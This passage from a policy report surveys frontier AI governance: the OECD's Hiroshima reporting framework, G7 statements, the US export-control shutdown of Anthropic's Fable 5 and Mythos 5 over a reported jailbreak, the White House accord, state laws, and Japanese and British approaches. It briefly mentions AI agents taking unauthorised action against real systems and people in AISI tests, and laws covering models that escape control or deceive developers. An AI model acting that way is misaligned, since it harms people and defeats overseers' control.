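### Who can report, and what the OECD checks

The Code promised "monitoring tools and mechanisms" to help organisations stay accountable. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor how companies apply the Code. The OECD tested a draft questionnaire that summer and opened the reporting framework on 7 February 2025.

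The first version had 39 questions in seven sections. They covered how an organisation identifies and manages risks, what it publishes about its systems, how it organises oversight and handles incidents, how it labels AI-generated content, and what it does for safety research and the wider public. Organisations could answer at any length.

Participation was open to organisations in OECD countries, members of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD) and other states that adhere to the OECD's AI Recommendation. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that this excluded organisations from up to 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including the United Arab Emirates, Indonesia and Nigeria.

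In another way the framework was very inclusive. The G7 wrote the Code for developers of "the most advanced AI systems", but the OECD's definition of advanced AI covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations, which includes most AI in use. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea could therefore report alongside OpenAI and Google.

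At launch, the OECD (2025) said the framework "monitors the application" of the Code. In practice, the OECD does this by collecting what organisations write about themselves. According to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff confirm that an organisation is in an eligible country, has answered all the questions and has supplied working links, but they "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The organisation attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. The OECD's page of published reports carries a similar disclaimer and adds that being listed does not certify compliance with the Code.

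The only penalty is removal from a web page that displays participants' names and logos. The OECD may remove an organisation that goes more than a year without reporting, gives false information or acts against what it reported. It can also ask for supporting material, which it does not publish. But it does not routinely check answers, so it would probably learn of a false one only from a journalist, a whistleblower or a rival.

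### The first round of reports, 2025

OECD pages give both 20 and 25 as the number of reports in the first round because more reports came out during 2025. The OECD had published 19 by 23 April and added a twentieth, from the Canadian firm TELUS Digital, on 28 May. Its September 2025 analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covered those 20. Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi, ABEJA and Infosys reported between October and December, which brought the total to 25. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page gives 25 as the number of reports in the September analysis, though five of those came out after it. The 2024 trial also happened to involve 20 organisations, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*.

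Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in 2025, but Meta and xAI did not. Nine of the 25 reporting organisations were Japanese and seven were American. None came from France, Italy or the United Kingdom.

The OECD found that larger technology firms had more advanced methods, especially for risks to society as a whole. Developers of highly capable models reported using capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they add safeguards. A few organisations were studying security problems that artificial general intelligence might cause. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but watermarks and similar technical labels were rare outside some large firms. Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses mostly gave such information in contracts.

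The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the analysis, also describes safety research and incident management as growing. One round of reports is weak evidence of growth, because there is no earlier round to compare it with. The organisations also volunteered to take part and described their own work, so the findings show what willing companies say they do.

Several participants told the OECD that the exercise had been useful internally, because legal, technical and executive teams had to agree on who was responsible for what. Companies get this benefit even if nobody outside reads the report, and it may matter most to those that had never written their procedures down.

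### The Brookings study

Bogen and colleagues work mainly at the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group. They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed company staff, civil society groups and people who had helped design the framework. Earlier studies had relied on organisations that took part, so the team also sought out those that had not.

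The team recruited people for the survey through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and researchers were the largest group to respond. About half of the respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. Awareness is probably lower among people with no link to AI governance, who were less likely to see the survey. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all submitted reports, fund Brookings. One author had also moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study appeared, but the findings are still critical.

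The main complaint is that readers cannot easily compare the reports. They ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and the appendix by Bogen and colleagues lists Microsoft's at 60 and Anthropic's at 10. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with information on particular models, and one focused mostly on models. Some wrote as developers and others as users of other companies' models. About a third relied heavily on links to pages that can change after the report appears, which makes it hard to see what a company said in a given year.

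The reports were also hard to verify. Many questions asked, in effect, whether an organisation did something, and the answers were general. Most organisations did not clearly separate their current practices from their plans. They described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Bogen and colleagues found that some of the developers under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than they could have, and pointed to their own published documents. This is a serious weakness for frontier AI because these companies' practices matter most.

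It was also unclear who the reports were for. A hospital choosing between two models needs to know their limitations and test results. A government official may want to see what the whole industry does, and a company's own staff may just want a reason to organize their procedures. The team suggested short summaries for general readers, with technical annexes for experts. It recommended that companies say which parts of a report an independent auditor had checked, who the auditor was, when they checked it, and what they found.

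Participating companies told the OECD that they strongly opposed any ranking of reports, saying it would punish honesty and discourage others from taking part. Bogen and the rest of the Brookings team argue that a company with good practices gains little reputation from reporting if readers cannot tell it from a company with poor ones. They add that companies may resist comparison because it would expose their gaps. The companies have a point as long as nobody verifies the answers, since a ranking would reward whoever wrote the most impressive report. Independent checks would weaken that objection but make a voluntary exercise more expensive.

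The incentives to take part already look weak. Seventeen organisations sat on the task force that advised on the framework's design, and fewer than half of them submitted a report.

### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. According to the OECD (2026), version 2.0 has a simpler, more structured format, in which model developers, application developers and deployers each answer the questions relevant to their role. It also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, and lets organisations refer to tools in an OECD catalogue.

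These changes partly address the comparability problem. Readers can now compare model developers' answers with less risk of setting a laboratory beside a consultancy. The separate roles also make it somewhat clearer who should report, though less clear who should read the reports. Verification has changed little. The OECD's announcement mentions no independent audits, and its staff still do not check the substance of the answers.

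The OECD wanted the revision to extend the framework "beyond large model developers", especially to small and medium-sized companies. The 35 new reports it published between 2 October and 19 November 2026 reflect this. Ten came from French organisations, among them RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported again, and the Canadian developer Cohere reported for the first time. The OECD still listed no organisation under the United Kingdom or Italy.

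More than 50 organisations pledged at the launch to complete a report using the new version. Fewer than half had one online by 19 November. The French developer Mistral AI and Japan's SoftBank were among those without a new report, and SoftBank's only earlier one dates from April 2025. The pledges had no final deadline because the OECD accepts reports at any time, but it asked organisations that wanted to be part of its next review to submit theirs by 1 September.

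That review has begun to appear in instalments. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* opened a series of articles on the new reports, and *Governing agentic AI* followed with early findings on how organisations govern AI agents. Another OECD article, *Bridging frameworks*, compares version 2.0 with the EU's rules.

### G7 statements since 2025: more about adoption

G7 leaders welcomed the principles and Code in 2023, citing the need to "manage risks and to protect individuals, society, and our shared principles" (G7, 2023). They wanted inclusive governance to meet those challenges. The Code's stated aim was "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI".

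By the June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, the G7's emphasis had shifted toward AI's economic benefits. The leaders' statement, *AI for Prosperity*, opens with AI's potential for growth and says that governments "must better drive innovation and adoption" (G7 (2025)). The word "risks" appears once, where the leaders acknowledge developing countries' concerns about "disruption and exclusion" from the technological revolution. The G7's preferred phrase had become "secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI", without the word "safe".

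Most of the Kananaskis commitments concern the use of AI. The leaders launched a competition to find solutions for public services and an AI Adoption Roadmap for small and medium-sized companies. In the roadmap, they promise support with computing power, examples of successful uses and exchanges of skilled staff. They also describe the Hiroshima process there as a way to build trust, so that more companies and customers will accept AI. The G7 said it would raise awareness of the reporting framework, but in the statement the leaders ask nothing new of the companies that build the most capable models.

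The Hiroshima Action Plan of March 2026 comes from the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026), a voluntary group of 66 countries and regions that support the process, rather than from the G7 itself. Representatives of 34 of them met in Tokyo, along with companies and international organisations. The plan keeps the older wording, "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", and consists mainly of workshops, training courses and shared information. Some of it concerns frontier AI. SaferAI, a European non-profit, offered a workshop on modelling large-scale risks from frontier systems, and Anthropic said it would report on its safety framework through the OECD. But the plan sets no target for how many developers should report and no standard for what they should disclose.

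The G7's digital ministers returned to specific dangers in their Paris declaration of 29 May 2026. They recognised that criminals and other malicious actors could misuse AI for cyberattacks and to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They also planned talks with the OECD and an international network of AI evaluation bodies on making risk assessment frameworks easier to compare. The stated purposes still include "promoting innovation and driving adoption of AI", and a separate chapter covers adoption as a source of economic growth.

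The G7 leaders took up frontier models themselves in Evian less than three weeks later. Their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* of 17 June is mostly about trade, energy and economic imbalances, with one paragraph on the models. Besides the request to finance ministers and central bankers, the leaders asked a G7 group of cyber experts to share more information and identify good practices in light of the new models, and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another. The statement does not mention the Hiroshima process or what developers should do before releasing a model.

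The G7 is therefore still interested in risk, and its concern about cyberattacks and financial stability was more specific in 2026 than in 2025. But who is supposed to act has changed. In 2023 the G7 asked developers to take 11 actions. The Paris and Evian texts mainly assign work to ministries, central banks and security agencies, and no text since Kananaskis adds to the actions the Code sets out for frontier developers.

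The United States, which takes over the presidency in 2027, is not obliged to continue the Hiroshima process. The reporting framework could continue anyway, because the OECD runs it and asks organisations to update their reports every year. But all the members would have to agree to a stricter Code.

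## What governs frontier AI in the United States?

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI safety. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to show the government new models before release, and in September six companies signed an accord with President Trump promising audits and internal controls. Both are voluntary. However, the government used export law in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The binding safety rules come from the states. California's law is already in force, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

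### Voluntary review before release

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to give the federal government their safety test results. Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025. On 2 June 2026, he signed an order that revived federal review of new models but made it voluntary, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Under the order, a developer can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will also get it early, S&P Global (2026) reports.

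According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), Anthropic gave the government a preview of its next model and worked with officials to reduce the risks. It then launched two versions. Fable 5 was open to the public and had safeguards against misuse, including use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted, and was available to a more limited group of users.

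### The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to the Miami Herald.

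The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic switched both off for everyone because it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. A company that already checked its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans.

The government was concerned about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that another US company had warned senior officials about one. The reported jailbreak gave access to the model's full cyber capabilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

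Anthropic disputed how serious this was in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), complaining that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company said it had seen a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It added that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the government's letter contained no evidence against its account.

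Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that the department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, carries out such assessments. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter, and argued that the law did not require them to.

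The shutdown ended in stages:

- **26 June:** A second letter let "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5. Anthropic said these partners were US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed offline.
- **30 June:** The department lifted the controls on both models.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 was due to return worldwide.

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick reserved the right to bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

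### Whether export law covers access to a model

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for something other companies may still do without one. As its legal basis, it cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

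The main legal dispute is whether a company exports anything when a foreigner types a question into its model. Export rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Handing over a model's parameters would probably count. But a Fable user sees only the answer, not the parameters or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat this as a release.

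The government's earlier practice also weakens its case. The export bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought the bureau lacked that power. The second ground has the further weakness that the regulation concerns a limited set of countries, while the order required licences for foreigners from every country, including Canadian civilians.

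The government can argue that access alone may transfer some of the technology, because foreign laboratories can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a rival on the answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to giving a foreigner a finished program, which the rules do not treat as a release even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that individual answers might count as controlled technology if someone needs them to build a controlled item, but the letter targeted the models and did not name any such item. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) still judged the government's authority plausible and the facts unclear.

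Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada who used Fable 5, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls a week later, which removed the immediate harm and made an early ruling on the main question less likely.

### Power without an AI statute

The order took both models off the market within hours, and the government did not have to find that Anthropic had broken any rule. The European Commission would need initial evidence of a breach before using its urgent powers.

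Export law is also much narrower than an AI statute would be. It lets officials restrict foreign access, but gives them no general power to make a developer test a model, publish the results or report an accident. The government obtained some of this by bargaining, but only from Anthropic. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected that private letters to individual companies were replacing public rules that apply to everyone.

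Since June, the voluntary review has looked less voluntary. When a member of Congress asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". But Anthropic had come forward, and the government still restricted its models. A developer could conclude that cooperating gives little protection, or that refusing to cooperate would be worse.

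*The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, describes the order as the compulsory pre-approval that Trump's June order had disclaimed, with even less process. It also suggests that the government may have treated Anthropic unequally. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. This does not prove a motive, and on 26 June OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. But without published criteria, nobody outside the government can check whether it treated the two companies alike.

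### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The six corporate signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, the developer of Grok. Amazon and Microsoft signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but did not sign the accord.

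The Accord follows the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House secured in 2023, but focuses on how companies supervise themselves. Its four layers are internal controls, an internal safety monitoring team, an outside auditor and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord as voluntary, and *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) reports that it leaves room for later legislation.

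The promises initially had no deadlines. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the administration's AI task force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, adopted its charter in October. On 3 December the task force agreed deadlines with the six companies.

| Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor the safety of models | 31 December 2026 |
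| Hire an outside auditor to do the same | 31 December 2026 |
| Set minimum standards for internal controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Begin board reviews | January 2027 |

Companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Until the standards appear, auditors will have to rely on each company's own safety framework or on tests of their own. Each company also chooses its auditor. Companies choose their financial auditors too, but financial auditors must follow professional rules and answer to a regulator, and AI auditing has no equivalent yet.

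A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Federal law already prohibits deceiving consumers, so a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might face a case, but one that openly missed the date would not. The remaining pressure is political and depends on what the administration cares about at the time. The companies made their promises to a president whose administration had shut off one signatory's best models three months earlier, and they may not want to anger it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

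### When safety coordination becomes an antitrust problem

US antitrust law limits what competing companies may agree on, including safety measures. On 18 September, eleven days before the signing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers treat company leaders' public support for slowing AI development as evidence of an illegal agreement. If rivals agreed to slow down, subscribers could be harmed much as they would be by price-fixing, because they would pay the same fee for a weaker product.

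The subscribers' difficulty is proving that there was an agreement. Under the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, showing that competitors behaved alike is not enough. Several chief executives can each decide that AI is moving too fast, and say so, without making an agreement. The law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation.

If AI developers did agree to delay a training run, a safety motive might not protect them under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from a society of professional engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the law does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is dangerous. Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

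Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, therefore asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks on safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that safety work need not wait for one. Each position makes sense for a different kind of cooperation. Sharing a newly found jailbreak or a method of testing for biological risks restricts nobody's business, so the legal risk is small. The risk is far greater when companies agree on when to release a model or how much computation to use in training it, and a coordinated slowdown would consist of such agreements.

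In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views on the question in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could protect agreements that suit the companies commercially, such as a shared pause in heavy spending or a safety standard that small rivals cannot afford to meet. Existing law already permits much technical cooperation, and companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan.

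Guidance offers limited protection because a favourable letter from the Justice Department does not stop customers from suing. If governments want developers to be able to slow down together, a statute requiring the slowdown would be safer for the companies than a private agreement. The Accord mostly avoids this problem because each company hires its own auditor and sets up its own team. The minimum standards could create the same problem if they limited how quickly companies may train or release models.

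### California's SB 53

State laws instead place the same duties on each company separately. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

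A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework has to explain how the company tests for "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a model escaping its developer's control, or a model committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

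When a large developer releases a frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. This duty matters because a company may use a powerful model for months before selling it.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger. The definition of an incident is fairly narrow. The theft of a model's parameters counts only if it leads to death or injury, whereas the theft itself is reportable under the EU's Code of Practice. A model's deception of its developer to get around safety controls counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

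The law also protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and trivial for the largest developers. Publicity and the risk of repeated violations probably deter them more than a single fine.

### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

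New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), it applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and also requires them to publish safety frameworks. Developers must report a critical incident to New York within 72 hours of establishing that it occurred, while California allows 15 days unless people are in imminent danger.

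| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Revenue line for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes |
| Incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

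Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is broadly similar and takes effect on the same day as New York's law. Its main addition is a requirement for annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies this requirement as the first in any state.

The Accord's auditors are due a year earlier, so its signatories should have some experience of audits before Illinois makes them compulsory. The Illinois duty will also still apply if a later president loses interest in the Accord. None of the three laws requires developers to get a licence before releasing a model.

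### What a threshold of 10^26 operations misses

California's law uses the same computation threshold as Biden's 2023 order, and so does New York's. When Biden issued the order, few if any released models had reached that threshold, but many people expected the next generations to pass it. By the usual rule of thumb, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach it.

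In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. Kaplan added in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models had typically been too high. The threshold therefore misses most of a leading developer's new models that year, and a state that relied on outside estimates might not notice.

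Anthropic still has some duties under these laws, because a company becomes a frontier developer once it trains a single model with more than 10^26 operations, and it must then have a safety framework. But California requires release reports and incident reports only for frontier models. A company could release a highly capable model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations without publishing a report on it, and SB 53 would not require the company to report an accident the model caused. A developer that always stayed below 10^26 operations would have no duties under SB 53, however large its revenue.

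Efficient models from other developers also fall below the compute thresholds. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported training its 2024 model V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the EU's.

The gap between what the EU and California cover is likely to widen. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. The EU's lower threshold would still cover a model with that capability after one year, but not after two. The European Commission could then designate the model based on its capabilities, a power California lacks. California's Department of Technology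 must review the state's definitions every year from 2027, but can only recommend that the legislature change them.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress could displace all three laws through pre-emption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. A budget bill in 2025 included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge in each case that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute.

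In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House then recommended that Congress replace state laws that unduly burden AI with a single national standard. States would keep their general powers, for example over fraud and the protection of children, but could not regulate the development of AI models. SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois largely regulate that development, so they would be obvious candidates for preemption.

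The framework is a proposal with no legal force. California was still applying SB 53 in November 2026, while New York was registering developers for a law due to take effect within weeks. Companies therefore have to prepare for the state laws even if they expect Congress to override them.

The Accord could become part of a federal law that replaces the state laws. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving it legal force. A statute based on the Accord would introduce outside audits nationwide, which California and New York do not require. But the commitments announced so far set no deadline for reporting incidents and do not require companies to publish a safety framework. If Congress pre-empted the state laws without adding those duties, developers would face more auditing but would be required to disclose less to the public.

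## How do Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada govern frontier AI?

None of these three governments can order a developer to hand over an unreleased model for testing. Japan has an AI statute without fines. The United Kingdom relies on a testing institute that developers cooperate with by choice, and Canada relies on a voluntary code from 2023. Japan and the UK began drafting binding powers in autumn 2026, but both drafts are narrower than the AI Act. Canada's Parliament is considering a bill on chatbots.

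All three countries mostly govern models that foreign companies build. Schwab and colleagues found that no developer headquartered in any of them had trained a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations by July 2026. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American. Canada's Cohere trains its own general-purpose models, though outside estimates put them below the threshold.

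### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. Its main purpose is to encourage the development and use of AI. It set up a headquarters of all cabinet ministers, led by the prime minister, and required a national plan.

Japan's government completed its first AI Basic Plan in December 2025 and published a draft revision six months later. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, officials were concerned about cyberattacks that exploit advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The draft proposed closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers. Japan also started the Hiroshima process, which its officials still promote abroad.

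Two articles of the Act cover what companies should do, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), a Japanese news report. Article 7 calls on businesses that use AI to cooperate with national and local policy. Article 16 lets the government collect information about AI development and analyse cases in which improper use has infringed people's rights. The government can then offer guidance and advice or take "other necessary measures". Companies that do not comply face no penalty.

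While the Diet was considering the bill, officials said they could publish the names of companies responsible for serious abuses. Being named could hurt a Japanese firm that depends on its reputation with local customers and ministries. It is probably a weaker threat to a foreign developer whose model Japanese businesses already depend on.

Japan otherwise relies on existing law to govern AI. In June 2023, for example, its privacy regulator warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive personal data without consent. Copyright and criminal law also apply to AI. These laws protect particular interests, but none requires developers to test whether their models can help someone build a weapon.

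Japanese ministries issue guidelines on matters the law does not cover. In 2026 the government drafted intellectual property rules that urge developers to disclose how they collect training data, according to Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*. *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (Amber V, 2026) reports that the public was sceptical of the final version because it is not binding. The EU AI Act, by contrast, requires a public summary of training data.

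### Why Japan now wants penalties

In October 2026 the Japanese government convened a working group of seven academics, lawyers and business representatives to review the Act. Members said that Article 16 worked in some cases but not others, and they doubted that it applied early enough. The article refers to cases where someone's rights have already been infringed, so it is unclear whether officials can ask for a report when harm is only likely. One member pointed out that industry-specific laws mostly cover the use of AI, which leaves model development and testing without rules.

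The strongest evidence against the voluntary approach came from the government itself. In a draft outline of 18 November, covered in 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), it acknowledged that some companies had not cooperated with inquiries under Article 16. The outline did not name the companies or describe the inquiries. Publicity might deter such refusals, but officials did not use it, at least in this document.

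The outline proposes five additions to the law:

- a duty to take safety measures
- a duty to report serious harm and to answer government requests for information
- government power to recommend safety measures and then order them
- penalties for failing to report or disobeying an order
- a larger role for Japan's AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models

The duties would apply only to highly capable AI that could play a central part in severe harm, such as a cyberattack or an attack with biological or nuclear weapons, or that could cause serious disruption by behaving unexpectedly. A foreign company would have the same duties as a Japanese one if people in Japan used its service to a certain extent. The outline sets no threshold for capability or use.

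The working group called the proposed penalties "indirect". If a developer released a model with weak safeguards and criminals used it to attack a Japanese hospital, the government would first have to ask the developer for information or order improvements, and could penalise the company only if it refused. The European Commission can fine a provider without that first step.

This restraint reflects the government's reasons for avoiding a stricter law. The outline rejects regulating AI development and use as such, and keeps the national policy of promoting AI to make Japan more competitive. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to deal with most risks. Some members of the working group also worried that companies would become too cautious if they were unsure whether the rules applied to them, and that Japanese firms would bear most of the burden if the government could not enforce the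 rules abroad.

The developers that testified disagreed about how much to regulate. Anthropic's Japanese branch called voluntary efforts insufficient and supported government oversight of frontier developers, including regular risk reports. Google opposed duties that apply before a company offers its AI to users, and wanted incident reporting limited to cases such as incidents that actually cause serious harm in Japan. SB Intuitions, SoftBank's AI developer, asked for rules that apply equally to services run from abroad.

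On 27 November a government panel outlined a bill based on this work. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the bill would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, and that the government wants to submit it to the Diet soon. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 100 million yen (about $628,000), with up to a year in prison for individuals. The bill would also allow on-site inspections of companies with inadequate safety measures. The fine would matter little to a large developer, but the inspection power could matter more because officials currently cannot require companies to show them anything.

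### The British bill that never came

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. Since 2023 its governments have asked existing regulators to apply shared principles, such as safety, transparency and accountability, within their own fields. The medicines regulator handles AI in medical devices, for example, and the financial regulator handles its use by banks.

In 2023, the privacy regulator issued a preliminary notice against Snap over a chatbot it had added to its messaging app. The regulator's provisional view was that Snap had not properly assessed the risks to children's privacy. Snap improved its assessment and the regulator closed the case. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's technology, but the case concerned Snap's product, not OpenAI's model.

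Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised to close this gap. That July, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned legislation, said ministers would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. The government has never introduced a bill to do this. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers now want an international agreement first and hope to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a larger group of major economies, to get one in 2027.

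UK ministers have sometimes sounded more willing to legislate. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release systems they could not adequately control, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) wrote that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

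### How the AI Security Institute tests unreleased models

Britain's main source of knowledge about frontier models is the AI Security Institute (AISI). The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It is part of the government but not a regulator.

Under agreements with developers, AISI staff can use a model before launch, sometimes with some of the safeguards switched off so that they can measure what the model can do. They test whether it can help with biological or chemical weapons, break into computer systems or carry out long tasks on its own. Other testers try to defeat the safeguards the company plans to release. AISI sends its findings to the company, which decides what to change and whether to launch.

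The institute publishes some of this work. In late 2024 it released the results of tests it ran with its American counterpart on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It has also published Inspect, free software for running evaluations. According to Schwab and colleagues, AISI disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during its capability tests. It counted 19 such events across ten test runs. More recently it found that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours.

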